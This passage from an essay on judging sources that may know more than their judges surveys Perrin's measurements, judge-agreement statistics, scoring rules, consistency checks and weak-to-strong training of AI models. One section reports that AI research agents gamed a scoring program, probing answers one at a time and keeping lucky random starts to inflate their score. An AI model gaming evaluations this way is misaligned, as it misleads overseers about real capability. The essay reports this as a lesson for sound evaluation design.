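Coko distinguishes two kinds of independence. Methods are theoretically independent if they rely on different assumptions, and genetically independent if the people using them didn't adjust their results to match each other. Perrin claimed both. He wrote that the methods could not have influenced one another even unconsciously. His example was a calculation from helium that a colleague made only after Perrin had published his research. The colleague's figure therefore did not influence Perrin, but the colleague could have known Perrin's figure.

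The values suggest that the sources were not fully independent. Eleven of the thirteen values in *Atoms* are above the modern one, and the average of all thirteen is 66, almost 10% too high. In 1909 Perrin thought 70.5 the most probable value, which is 17% too high. For heat radiation, he had two estimates, 61 from Planck and 77 from Lorentz, and he remarked that their average, 69, was very close to his other results. Planck's figure was nearly correct. Millikan's measurements of the charge on the electron gave 59, only 2% below the modern value, but Perrin distrusted one of the corrections behind it. He applied a different correction, based on experiments in his own laboratory, and adopted 67 instead. He gave physical reasons for this, but the change replaced a more accurate value with a less accurate one that was closer to his own.

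Einstein paid more attention to the disagreement. The Collected Papers of Albert Einstein give Planck's figure more exactly as 61.75, so Perrin's was 14% higher. In a November 1909 letter, *To Jean Perrin*, Einstein wrote that a precise determination of molecular sizes seemed to him "of enormous importance" because of its bearing on Planck's work. He suspected that Perrin had misjudged the size of the grains and asked for further experiments. The agreement was close enough to show that molecules exist, but not to give their number within 10%, and averaging more results would not have corrected errors that were all in the same direction.

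A rough calculation shows why independence matters. Suppose that, if there were no molecules, each method would be equally likely to give a value in any of ten ranges. The chance that twelve more methods would all land in the same range as the first would then be one in a trillion. But suppose there is a 1% chance that a shared assumption or some unreported adjustment would have made them agree even without molecules. The chance of agreement without molecules is then just over 1%, so the agreement multiplies the odds in favour of molecules by about 100, no more than the bright spot did for Fresnel. A fourteenth method would add almost nothing, so it would be more useful to look for a shared mistake.

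A deeper objection comes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen (2008), who points out in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers* that each experiment counts as a measurement of N only if one already accepts the molecular theory. Perrin assumed, for instance, that a visible grain has the same average energy of motion as a molecule. On this reading, Perrin gave the theory's quantities consistent measured values, which any good theory needs, but did not prove that molecules are real.

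The assumptions did not guarantee agreement, though, and Perrin had a partial answer. Combining two formulas that both contain N removes it and leaves a relation between observable quantities. For example, one can predict how fast tiny spheres spread through water from the brightness of the light from a furnace. Thirteen formulas give twelve such relations, and a judge who doubts molecules can test every one.

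Disagreement can mislead judges too. In the 1820s the French chemist Jean-Baptiste Dumas measured the densities of mercury and sulphur vapour, and the atomic weights he obtained were inconsistent. By 1836 he wanted to erase the word "atom" from science. Chemists later found that the inconsistency arose because mercury vapour consists of single atoms and sulphur vapour of molecules with several. Perrin faced a similar conflict in 1908, when Victor Henri filmed Brownian motion and concluded that Einstein's formula for it did not apply. Perrin already trusted the molecular explanation, so he doubted Einstein's reasoning until his students measured the motion of grains of known size and confirmed the formula.

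### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

If sources are independent, their agreement can also show how reliable each one is. Suppose three judges answer a long list of yes-or-no questions, and nobody has an answer key. The correct answer is yes for half of the questions, and each judge is as accurate on those as on the rest. The first and second judges agree on 74% of the questions, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%.

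Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are *a* and *b* and their errors are independent, they agree on a share

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

of the questions. Let m be twice this share minus 1. A little algebra gives

m = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

For the three pairs, m is 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third removes the second and third judges and leaves the first judge's factor squared:

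(2a − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

So 2a − 1 is 0.8, which means the first judge is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for the second judge and 70% for the third.

We can also use these figures to decide how much weight each verdict deserves. If the best judge says yes and the other two say no, the best judge's verdict gives odds of 9 to 1 for yes, and the other two verdicts give odds of 4 to 1 and 7 to 3 for no. Multiplying the odds for no gives about 9.3 to 1, so the majority is only slightly more likely to be right than the dissenter.

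In 1979 Alexander Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a general method for estimating judges' error rates when the true answers are unknown, and illustrated it with five anaesthetists' ratings of 45 patients' fitness for surgery. The method starts from a provisional set of answers, such as the majority's, and uses them to estimate each judge's error rates. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to the better judges, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. In 1980 Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed that two medical tests are enough to estimate the error rates if doctors use both on two groups of patients in which the disease is not equally common. The six unknowns are each test's two error rates and the share of ill patients in each group, and the results supply six independent numbers. The tests must have the same error rates in both groups, and their errors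 must be independent among patients with the same true condition.

The calculation for the three judges assumes that they are better than chance and that their errors are independent. Judges who were right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree with each other exactly as often, so their agreement rates cannot be used to distinguish good judges from equally bad ones. Errors that are not independent can also make the estimates wrong. Suppose the second and third judges learned from the same textbook and share enough mistakes to agree on 80% of the questions instead of 62%, while everything else stays the same. The calculation then gives accuracies of 75% for the first judge, 97% for the second and 82% for the third, so the first judge appears to be the worst despite being the best.

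A fourth judge would help to detect this. Four judges form six pairs, which give six equations for four unknown accuracies, and if the errors are independent all six should fit. But the check can pass when everyone has learned the same mistakes, because the method then treats the shared belief as the truth. If every physicist on the panel of 1899 had said that energy varies continuously, the method would have rated them all as perfectly accurate on that question. (How often AI models make the same errors is a question for a later section.)

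Another way to estimate accuracy on unlabelled data is to learn from systems that have already been graded. Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Evaluate*, consider a company that wants to choose a model for turning questions into database queries but has no correct queries to test it against. They train an evaluator on a pool of other models whose accuracy is known under many conditions. The evaluator learns how changes in a model's behaviour relate to changes in its accuracy, then uses this to estimate a new model's accuracy. The method still depends on answer keys for the earlier models. If those keys marked answers wrong for being ahead of current knowledge, the evaluator could learn to do the same.

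### When an informed minority is right

Counting votes works badly when most people make the same plausible mistake. Many people believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Asking people how confident they are may not help, since those who are wrong can be just as sure as those who are right.

Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, also asked people to predict how others would answer. People who think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania expect nearly everyone to say "yes" with them. People who know the capital is Harrisburg often also know that the mistake is common, so they expect many others to say "yes". As a result, "no" gets more votes than the group predicts. Prelec, Seung and McCoy called such an answer surprisingly popular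 and proposed choosing it over the majority's.

Suppose 60 of 100 people say yes and predict that 90% of the group will say yes, while the other 40 say no and predict that 65% will say yes.

| | Actual votes | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia is the capital | 60% | 80% |
| Philadelphia is not the capital | 40% | 20% |

"No" loses the vote but is twice as popular as predicted, so the method selects it. The researchers tested the method on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses of skin lesions and the prices of works of art. It made about 21% fewer errors than majority voting and 24% fewer than voting weighted by confidence.

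The method grew out of Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004), a way of rewarding honest answers that nobody can check. Each answer earns

log(share who gave it / average predicted share),

using a geometric average of the predictions. In the example, with natural logarithms, "no" earns 0.89 and "yes" earns −0.28. Respondents also earn points for predicting the group's answers well. Prelec proved that, in a large group, honesty gives each person the highest expected score if everyone else is honest too. The proof assumes that people start from the same prior beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have since received.

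Either method could have worked in 1899 only if some of the physicists had evidence for the right answer. Nobody on the panel had evidence for quanta, and the idea would probably not have been on the ballot, so it could not have been surprisingly popular. The methods would have had a better chance with Wien's law. Lummer, Pringsheim and Beckmann had seen measurements that did not fit it, and they knew that most of their colleagues still trusted it. If other specialists had underestimated the number of doubters, "Wien's law fails at long wavelengths" could have been surprisingly popular.

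By 1913 the light quantum had a few supporters, but physicists knew it was unpopular. If 2% of physicists accept an idea and everyone predicts 2%, the idea is no more popular than expected, so the method does not select it. If they predict 1%, the method selects the idea, but it would also select any fringe belief that is slightly more common than people think. In 1904 a poll of physicists outside France could have favored N-rays for the same reason. Dissenters' awareness that they are in a minority is evidence only if they have observed different things from the majority, and disputes about the foundations of physics are often about how to interpret observations that both sides know.

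### What contradictions can reveal

A judge who cannot tell whether a system's answers are right may still notice that two of them contradict each other. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr, 2023) proposes using such contradictions to test AI systems that exceed their judges. The judge asks related questions whose answers must obey a simple rule, and looks for violations.

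They tried it in three areas. In chess, they used Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any human. If there are no pawns on the board and neither side can castle, a position and its mirror image are equally good, but the engine sometimes gave them very different evaluations. In forecasting, they asked GPT-4 to predict sporting records in future years. A record can only stay the same or improve, but in some of the model's forecasts it got worse. In law, a model deciding on bail sometimes denied it to a defendant, then granted it when the researchers added a serious crime to the defendant's record. The chess engine's failures were rare, but a person who plays chess badly could recognise them.

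Contradictions set a minimum on the number of errors. If a system gives incompatible answers to 20% of pairs of yes-or-no questions, at least one answer in each of those pairs is wrong, so at least 10% of all its answers are wrong. Consistency sets no such minimum on correct answers, because a system could answer every pair consistently and be wrong every time. A forecaster can always satisfy the rule that the chances of an event happening and not happening must add up to 100% simply by giving each a 50% chance.

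In practice, inconsistency may still be a useful warning. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), by Paleka and colleagues, measured inconsistency by how much a trader could earn from it. If a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance and its opposite 50%, the trader can sell it a bet on each for a total of $1.10 and pay out only $1. More consistent language models also tended to make more accurate forecasts. Training a model only to be consistent could weaken that connection, because there are easier ways to avoid contradictions than learning about the world.

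The physics of 1899 would have failed some consistency tests, and its critics used such tests to find real problems with equipartition and Wien's law. But Planck's derivation of the correct radiation law was inconsistent too. In one step he divided energy into separate portions, and in another he used an electromagnetic theory in which energy varies continuously. A judge who preferred the most consistent theory would have had a reason to reject Planck's, even though it was more accurate.

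### Training a model to be coherent

Some researchers use coherence to get more accurate answers from a language model without giving it any labels. Collin Burns and colleagues introduced an early method in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They turned each question into two statements, one with the answer yes and one with the answer no, and recorded the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while reading each statement. They then trained a small program, called a probe, to turn this activity into a probability that the statement is true. For the two probabilities *p* and *q*, training minimised

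(p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)².

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes the probe for always giving 50%. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly.

Features other than truth can also satisfy these conditions. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), proved that a probe can score perfectly by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. In one experiment, they added one of two irrelevant words to each question at random, and the probe often learned to detect which word they had added. It also sometimes learned the opinion of a character mentioned in the text instead of the correct answer.

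A later method, internal coherence maximisation, compares answers to many different questions. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues describe it in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). It searches for the set of labels with the highest value of

α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions),

where α sets the balance between the two. Mutual predictability is high if the model, shown all the other questions with their labels, would give each remaining question the label it already has. The search starts with a few random labels, then adds and changes labels, mostly keeping changes that raise the total. Finally, the developers train the model on the resulting labels.

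For large datasets, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* describes a faster version. The model labels everything, then a program removes the contradictions and splits the data into several parts. For each part, developers train a copy of the model on the other parts and use it to relabel that part. They then merge the new labels and repeat.

Models trained this way did about as well as models trained on correct labels on tests of mathematical solutions, common misconceptions and the helpfulness of answers. The researchers also tried a task that people find hard, guessing from a blog post whether its author is a man or a woman. People were right about 60% of the time, and the model was right about 80% of the time without any correct labels from people. The researchers then used the method to train a reward model, which rates answers during further training, for Anthropic's Claude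 3.5 Haiku. The reward model scored 75.0% on a standard test, compared with 72.2% for one trained on human labels.

These results are good evidence that a model can have more knowledge than its human judges, and that developers can bring out this knowledge without labels. But the researchers could confirm the gains only because they had the correct answers. The method also failed when the model had no prior basis for grouping the examples as they wanted. When they invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, the model did no better than chance at finding it.

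*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for such successes and failures. It defines coherence as the joint probability that the original model assigns to all its answers. The most coherent set of answers is therefore the one with the shortest description, given the model's prior probabilities. The paper proves that choosing this set improves a model when those prior probabilities approximate well the process that produced the data.

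A language model trained only on the physics in print in 1899 would not meet this condition for questions about quanta. Its texts describe light as a wave and treat energy as continuous in thousands of connected statements, each of which makes the others more predictable. Labelling the quantum answer "true" would make many of those statements harder to predict, so the most coherent set of labels would mark it "false" and contain the same error as the textbooks. Training on those labels would make the model more likely to repeat the error.

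## The view that later results should decide and trust should follow the record

Physicists corrected the textbooks of 1899 because experimenters made new measurements. A judge who expects this to happen again need not mark a strange answer right or wrong today. The judge can record the answer and the probability the source gives it, then wait for later results. Meanwhile, the judge trusts the source on new questions to the extent that its earlier answers have turned out to be true.

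Under this rule, the panel of 1899 would not have needed to understand quanta. It would have recorded both machines' answers, then credited the first machine for its radiation formula once the measurements of 1900 supported it. The second machine would have received no credit for its answer, that the ether adds an undetectably small amount of energy, because no instrument could have confirmed it.

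### Scoring a probability

A source is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its claims come true, so that about 70% of the claims it rates at 70% are true. Calibration alone is not enough, since a forecaster who gives the long-run average every day is calibrated but tells nobody anything new. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, noted that meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to assess forecasts, largely because they could not agree on a scale. In its usual form for yes-or-no questions, the score now named after him is the average of

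(p − x)²,

where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the claim comes true and 0 if it does not. A perfect score is 0. The table compares three forecasters who assess the same 20 claims, ten of which come true.

| Forecasts | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for all 20 claims | Yes | 0.25 |
| 90% for ten claims, of which nine come true, and 10% for the other ten, of which one comes true | Yes | 0.09 |
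| 100% and 0% for the same two groups | No | 0.10 |

The score also gives a source no reason to misstate its beliefs. If a source thinks a claim has probability q but states p, the score it expects is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The source can change only the last term, which is smallest when p equals q. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. Many plausible scores lack it. If the judge averaged the plain distance between p and x, a source that believed a claim to be 70% likely would expect a score of 0.42 for saying so and a lower, better score of 0.30 for claiming to be certain. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), proper scores began in meteorology and are now also important in economics, as a way to find out what people believe. The judge needs to know how each question turned out, but nothing else about the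 subject.

A source's record can supply the figure missing from the argument about base rates, the share of its claims that are true. The best guide to a surprising answer, though, is the source's record on questions where it contradicted the experts, and that smaller record gives a less precise estimate. Suppose a system has answered 100 questions that have since been settled, and was right on 80. Its true success rate is probably between 71% and 87%. It contradicted the experts on 12 of those questions and was right on eight, which is compatible with a success rate on such questions anywhere from 39% to 86%.

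### How a novice can choose between experts

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third parties' appraisals of the two experts (including the degrees the two hold), signs of bias, and track records.

The first four all have weaknesses. A novice usually cannot follow the arguments, though they may learn something if one expert answers every objection and the other does not. Agreement adds nothing if the other experts would have agreed whether or not the claim was true, as a guru's followers would. Degrees mainly show that a candidate satisfied the established authorities. Bias is sometimes easy to spot. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of reports funded by nonprofit organisations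 reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. But if a whole field shares a bias, an outsider will struggle to detect it.

Goldman thinks track records "may provide the novice's best source of evidence". He argues that a novice can mark some of an expert's past answers without being an expert, because a statement the novice cannot judge now can be easy to check later. Few people in 2000 could have said whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will be able to see. Someone who cannot repair an air-conditioning system can still tell whether it works after the repair. If an expert repeatedly gets such things right, and each question had thousands of possible answers, luck is a poor explanation.

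Luck is a better explanation when the questions are simple and many people are guessing. If 1,024 people each guess ten times whether a share price will rise or fall, there is a 63% chance that at least one will get all ten right. A judge who hears only about that person will be badly misled, so the judge has to choose whose answers to record before the results come in.

A novice often has no record to consult. Goldman admits that a juror cannot look up the past performance of two expert witnesses. He suggests that experts with proven records can vouch for others, including the people they train. This widens the range of people a novice can trust, but the novice then relies again on current expert opinion. When Planck, Rubens and their two colleagues recommended Einstein in 1913, they vouched for his ability but counted the light quantum among his mistakes.

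A more general objection is that novices lack some of the expertise needed to interpret a record. After Le Verrier correctly predicted Neptune, his record favoured his next proposal, the planet Vulcan, and only a new theory of gravity showed that the two problems were different. The online essay *Evaluating expertise* contrasts judging experts purely by their past accuracy with examining how they reach their conclusions, which helps estimate how far their expertise extends. But examining Le Verrier's reasoning would not have helped much, because it was equally good both times.

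### Training on labels from a weaker source

AI developers cannot wait decades for results before they train a system. They can train it on the fallible labels available now and hope it will become more accurate than those labels, or train it only on questions that people have already settled and hope the skill carries over to harder ones.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied the first approach at OpenAI. They used a small language model in place of the human judge and a much larger one in place of the system that knows more. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained the large model on those labels, mistakes included. Then they compared the large model with a copy trained on correct answers. Their measure was the performance gap recovered,

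PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where the student is the large model trained on weak labels and the ceiling is the copy trained on correct ones. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that merely imitated its supervisor would score 0.

| Task | Gap recovered by simple training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
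| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, which raised the figure from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, up to more than 40% when the two models were closer in size | Training a series of models, each on labels from the next smaller one |
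| Predicting which chatbot replies people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | First training on the conversations without the ratings, which added 10 to 20 points |

Students almost always did better than their supervisors, which was not obvious in advance. Burns and colleagues suggest that the student already had the relevant knowledge and that the weak labels mainly specified the task. The student also learned some of the supervisor's errors. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell as training continued. With unlimited data, simple training should make the student imitate its supervisor perfectly.

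The results were worst on preference ratings, the task closest to how developers train chatbots. Burns and colleagues also give two reasons why even the better results may be too optimistic. The large models' training data included a great deal of text by people who knew the answers, but nobody has written down the answers to questions beyond human knowledge. Future systems trained on human writing may also imitate human mistakes more easily than these models imitated a smaller model's mistakes. A model trained on the physics of 1899 would have both problems, because its texts would contain the judges' errors but not the correct answer.

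*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) supports the idea that the student's knowledge comes from somewhere other than its supervisor. It tested hundreds of saved copies of language models from different stages of pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. Students began to outperform their supervisors only after enough pre-training, and the change was fairly abrupt.

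### Learning which labels to trust

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) uses a weak model's record to decide which of its individual labels to trust. The method first has the weak model answer questions with known answers, then trains a small network to predict, from the weak model's internal activity, whether each answer is right. On other tests, this network selects the labels most likely to be correct, and a stronger model trains only on those.

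In one experiment, a weak model that averaged 43% accuracy on five multiple-choice tests supplied labels for a student that scored 73.8% before training. Unselected labels raised the student's score to 74.7%, selected labels to 80.9%, and correct labels to 81.2%. Selected labels did significantly worse than correct ones in only two of eight model pairings. Selected labels also came close to correct ones on competition mathematics, but selection mattered less there. One student improved from 18.9% to 26.6% with selected labels and to 26.0% with unselected ones.

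The network's predictions became less reliable when the type of task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. A record on one kind of question therefore helps a judge assess answers to similar questions, but the answer the judge most needs help with may be unlike any in the record.

Some settled answers may be indispensable. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove this for a simplified kind of student whose predictions depend linearly on its labels. They construct two situations with identical questions, supervisors' answers and resulting students, where only the truth differs. Training on the first supervisor's labels produces a student better than that supervisor in one situation and worse in the other. Without any correct answers, no method can tell the two situations apart. For students of this kind, the number of correct answers needed to choose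 well depends on how many supervisors there are and how much remains unknown about them, not on the size of the student, so even a few settled questions can be very valuable.

The highest reported PGR comes from AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that two of them spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a set of chat preferences and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When the researchers tried another of the agents' methods on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

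The agents could submit answers to the scoring program as often as they liked, and some used this to work out the correct ones. They changed a single answer and checked whether the score rose. They also tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score highest. A score obtained this way is a poor guide to how a system will do on new questions, so the judge has to record each answer before the source learns anything about the result.

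### From easy questions to hard ones

The second approach, training only on settled questions, assumes that what a system learns from easy questions helps it with hard ones. Earlier studies disagreed on whether it does. In 2024 Peter Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. The same year, Zhiqing Sun and colleagues found that models trained to answer easy problems did not always improve on harder ones, but models trained to grade answers to easy problems could.

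Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used a finer measure of difficulty. They collected the results of thousands of language models on six tests and fitted a formula from educational testing, in which a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))).

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is two units higher has an 88% chance. Kordi and colleagues sorted each test's questions into ten groups by difficulty, trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most with questions of similar difficulty to the training questions. The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and when the difference was large, the trained model sometimes did worse than before training.

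This is a warning against assuming that success on easy questions will carry over to harder ones, but it does not refute the earlier results. Kordi and colleagues measured what is difficult for language models, which was only weakly related to what is difficult for people, so the questions hardest for the models can include some that people find easy. A human judge faces a different gap, between questions people can answer and questions they cannot, and some of the questions people cannot answer may be fairly easy for a model. The models in the study were small by current standards, with at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

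### What a record leaves out

Some questions take too long to settle. A judge who recorded Einstein's light quantum proposal in 1905 would have waited 18 years for Compton's experiment, and Kelvin, who died in 1907, did not live to see the result. Other questions may never be settled, such as what would have happened if a government had chosen a different policy. Suspending judgement also doesn't help a doctor who has to treat a patient today, although the doctor can at least use a source's record to help decide how much weight to give its advice.

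The delay also biases the record, because questions that can be settled quickly enter it first. Suppose a system is right on 95% of questions that people can settle within a year and on 40% of those that take 20 years. After five years its recorded accuracy will be 95%, and a judge who relies on that figure for the 20-year questions will trust the system far too much.

By the time a question is settled, developers may have replaced the system that answered it. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, observe that the top ten places in a popular ranking of language models seldom include one released more than two months earlier. A new version may be better on average and still have lost an ability that earned the old version its record. (Testing a new model on past events would produce a long record at once, but the model may already know what happened, a problem for a later section.)

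Somebody also has to decide when a question is settled. Judges would have scored relativity as wrong after Kaufmann's experiment and as right after Bucherer's, though neither experiment could settle the question. A proper score rewards a source for predicting what the judges will record, which is not always the truth. If the judges reach the wrong verdict on 10% of true claims, a source that is certain a claim is true gets its best expected score by stating a probability of 90%. If it knows that the judges will reject a particular true claim, it does best by giving that claim a probability of zero.

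### Getting results sooner

People who hold this view can reduce the delay by choosing questions that will resolve soon and are as similar as possible to the slow ones. They can also test each new version of a system on fresh questions for a trial period before relying on it. And they can split a long-term claim into consequences that experimenters can test sooner, each with its own probability.

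Suppose the machine of 1899 had claimed that light itself consists of quanta and had listed four consequences. The panel gives the claim a 0.5% chance of being true. It thinks each consequence is certain if the claim is true and has a 5% chance if it is false, so each confirmed consequence multiplies the odds by 20. The table shows how the probability would have risen, first if all four confirmations count and then if only the last two do.

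| Consequence | Year of the result | All four count | Only the last two count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wien's law fails at long wavelengths | 1900 | 9% | 0.5% |
| The electron's charge is close to 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ electrostatic units | 1908 | 67% | 0.5% |
| Electrons knocked out of metals by light follow Einstein's straight line, with slope h | 1916 | 98% | 9% |
| X-rays scattered at 90 degrees lengthen by 0.024 ångströms | 1923 | 99.9% | 67% |

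On the first count, the panel would have thought the claim more likely than not 15 years before Compton's experiment. But the first two consequences follow from Planck's radiation formula, which physicists accepted without believing that light consists of quanta. Both results would have been just as likely if the formula were right and light did not consist of quanta, so they are evidence for the machine's reliability but not for this claim. To see that the second count is better, the panel would have had to understand which parts of the theory each result depended on.

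## The view that some right answers cannot be recognised in their own time

Waiting for results helps only a judge who can tell what the results mean, and sceptics doubt that a judge always can. This doubt goes back at least to Plato's dialogue *Meno*, from the early fourth century BC. Meno asks Socrates how anyone can search for a thing without knowing at all what it is, and how Socrates would know, if he came across it, that it was what he had been looking for.

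Socrates replies that the soul learned everything before birth and only needs reminding. To demonstrate, he asks an uneducated slave boy for a square with twice the area of one whose sides are two feet long. The boy suggests sides of four feet, which gives 16 square feet when he needs eight. He then tries three feet, which gives nine. After more questions, he agrees that the side he wants is the diagonal of the original square.

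The boy's success has a simpler explanation than memories from before birth. He did not know the answer, but he knew what condition it had to meet, and he could check it by counting square feet. Cole's audience could likewise check his factors by multiplying them. Meno's question is harder to answer when the right answer would also change what people count as a good answer.

### Standards that change with the theory

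In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists normally work within a paradigm, a shared body of theory, model solutions and standards. When two paradigms compete, their supporters disagree partly about which questions a theory has to answer. Christiaan Huygens and Gottfried Leibniz objected that Newton's gravity acted across empty space. By their standards, a theory of motion had to explain how one body pushes another, and Newton's did not. Physicists who grew up with Newton's theory gradually stopped asking for such an explanation. Einstein's theory of gravity answered the old question in 1915.

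In a later essay Kuhn listed five qualities scientists look for in a theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He thought scientists agree on these qualities but weigh them differently. In 1913 a physicist who cared most about consistency had good reason to reject the light quantum, because nobody could reconcile it with interference. One who cared more about fruitfulness had a reason to keep it, since it predicted a straight-line relationship that experimenters could test. Kuhn's argument applies less well to Wien's law, because everyone in Berlin agreed that a radiation formula should fit the readings, and opinion changed within months once the readings were good enough.

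In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery*, the molecular geneticist Gunther Stent (1972) called a discovery premature, or ahead of its time, if nobody can connect its implications to accepted knowledge by "a series of simple logical steps". His main example was Oswald Avery's work on a bacterium that causes pneumonia. The dangerous strain has a protective capsule, which a harmless mutant strain has lost the ability to make. An extract of the dangerous strain can restore that ability in some of the mutants. In 1944 Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty showed that the active substance in the extract was DNA.

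Biochemists then thought that DNA repeated the same four units in a regular order, much as starch repeats one, and a molecule like that could not carry hereditary information. Stent found that only one of the 20 essayists in a 1950 symposium on the first 50 years of genetics gave Avery's result more than a passing mention. That essayist doubted that the DNA was pure. Stent also counted Polanyi's theory of adsorption among the premature discoveries.

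Others have disputed the example. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg submitted a *Reply to Gunther Stent on Alleged 'Prematurity' of the Work of Avery* to *Scientific American*, which did not publish it. Cobb (2016), in *A Speculative History of DNA*, writes that scores of researchers soon accepted from Avery's result that genes are made of DNA, though some resisted. The result also led Erwin Chargaff to study DNA closely, and he found that the proportions of its four units differ between species. This removed the main reason for thinking that DNA could carry no information. Some scientists therefore took Avery seriously before the steps that Stent found missing in 1944 were in place, and their work helped supply those steps.

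Acceptance was also less sudden than Stent believed. He wrote that a 1952 experiment on viruses by Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase had an immediate and dramatic effect. According to Cobb, that experiment was too contaminated to settle the matter, and Hershey argued a year later that DNA was probably not the only carrier of heredity. As late as 1961, an article in *Nature* still allowed for genes made of protein.

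Stent thought that scientists could also identify premature claims in their own time. His example was experiments in which animals seemed to acquire a learned task after being injected with tissue extract from animals that had already learned it. Hardly any neurophysiologists had bothered to check these results, and Stent saw no point in checking them, because even if they were true, nobody could have connected them with the accepted view of the brain. Later experimenters could not confirm the transfer, and researchers gave up the idea. Avery's true result and this false one both fit Stent's definition, so a judge can use the definition to predict which claims scientists will ignore, but not to tell which of those claims are right.

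### Successful theories that were false

The philosopher Larry Laudan questioned whether a theory's success, the evidence that judges rely on most, shows that the theory is true. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), he listed a dozen once-successful theories that scientists now reject. They include the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric, the theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston, and theories of the ether. Laudan guessed that there were about six such theories for every successful one whose basic objects scientists still believe exist.

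Some theories on the list, such as the medical theory of the four humours, did little more than fit what their supporters already knew. The caloric theory did more, because it helped correct Newton's calculation of the speed of sound in air. Newton's figure was about 15% too low because he ignored the warming of the air as a sound wave squeezes it. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace reasoned that squeezing air releases hidden caloric and so warms it. His correction multiplies Newton's speed by the square root of about 1.4, or about 1.18, which gives the right answer even though caloric does not exist.

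Even so, Laudan's ratio does not show that success is poor evidence of truth. Suppose that one theory in 120 is true, and that all true theories succeed but only 5% of false ones do. Success then multiplies the odds that a theory is true by 20, yet about six false theories succeed for each true one. The list is better evidence that true theories were rare.

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Kyle Stanford offered an explanation for the failures. Scientists often choose a fundamental theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if the right theory is among the candidates. Stanford argues from the history of biology that it repeatedly was not. Darwin, for example, proposed that all parts of a parent's body send particles to the reproductive cells. Stanford argues that Darwin never seriously considered the alternative that parents and children are alike because both develop from the same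 inherited material.

A theory nobody has thought of can greatly change how likely the known theories are. Suppose a judge gives each of two known theories a 45% chance of being true and leaves 10% for theories nobody has thought of. An experiment then produces a result that had a 5% chance under the first theory and a 0.05% chance under the second. A judge who compares only the known theories will give the first a 99% chance. But if the missing theories would have made the result certain, the first theory's chance is only 18%. Nobody can do the second calculation at the time, because nobody knows what the missing theories predict.

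Stanford's argument is a bigger problem for people looking for an answer than for people judging one. The machine of 1899 would have told the panel about quanta, so the panel would not have needed to come up with the idea itself. The panel would still have had a reason to be less confident that energy is continuous, since physicists had never compared that belief with a serious alternative.

### Buying work that the buyer cannot judge

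The sceptics' worry is a practical one in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. One leading plan is to have AI systems do much of the alignment research. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) that the main obstacle will be the ignorance of the people outsourcing it. He begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink.

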